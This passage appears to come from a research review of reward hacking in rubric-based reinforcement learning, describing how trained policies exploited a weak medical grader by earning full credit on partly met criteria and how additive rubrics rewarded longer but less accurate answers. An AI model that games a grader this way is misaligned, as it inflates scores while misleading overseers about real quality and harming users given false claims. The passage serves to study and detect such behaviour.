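With the weak grader, most of the apparent progress late in training was false. The most common grading error was giving full credit to answers that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak medical grader to about the same extent. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger grader was still improving at the end of training.

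Since language models did the grading, the panel might simply have been stricter. *Rubric Dropout* argues that a fixed bias shifts a judge's whole curve by a constant, so it can't make one curve fall while another rises. But not every bias is fixed. A judge that marks down long answers, for instance, will become harsher as a policy's answers grow longer. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid some of this uncertainty by planting known biases in the grader, so they can identify when a policy starts to exploit one.

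Mahmoud and colleagues also found a cheaper way to decide when to stop training, which requires no judge. They showed the policy the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how much less probable those answers were when the policy couldn't see the rubric. This gap narrowed as the policy learned what the rubric rewarded. It followed the panel's scores closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and reached its best value within 100 steps of when the panel's scores peaked. The method only measures progress towards the rubric, so it can't detect what the rubric leaves out.

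Omissions from the rubrics mattered even with the stronger grader. Judges who used the rubrics preferred the trained policy, but equally capable judges without them preferred the original model. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Every criterion in these datasets added points for something desirable, so a policy could gain by including more material and lose little by including false or irrelevant claims. A better grader can't correct that, because someone who knows the subject has to notice the false claims and add criteria that penalise them.
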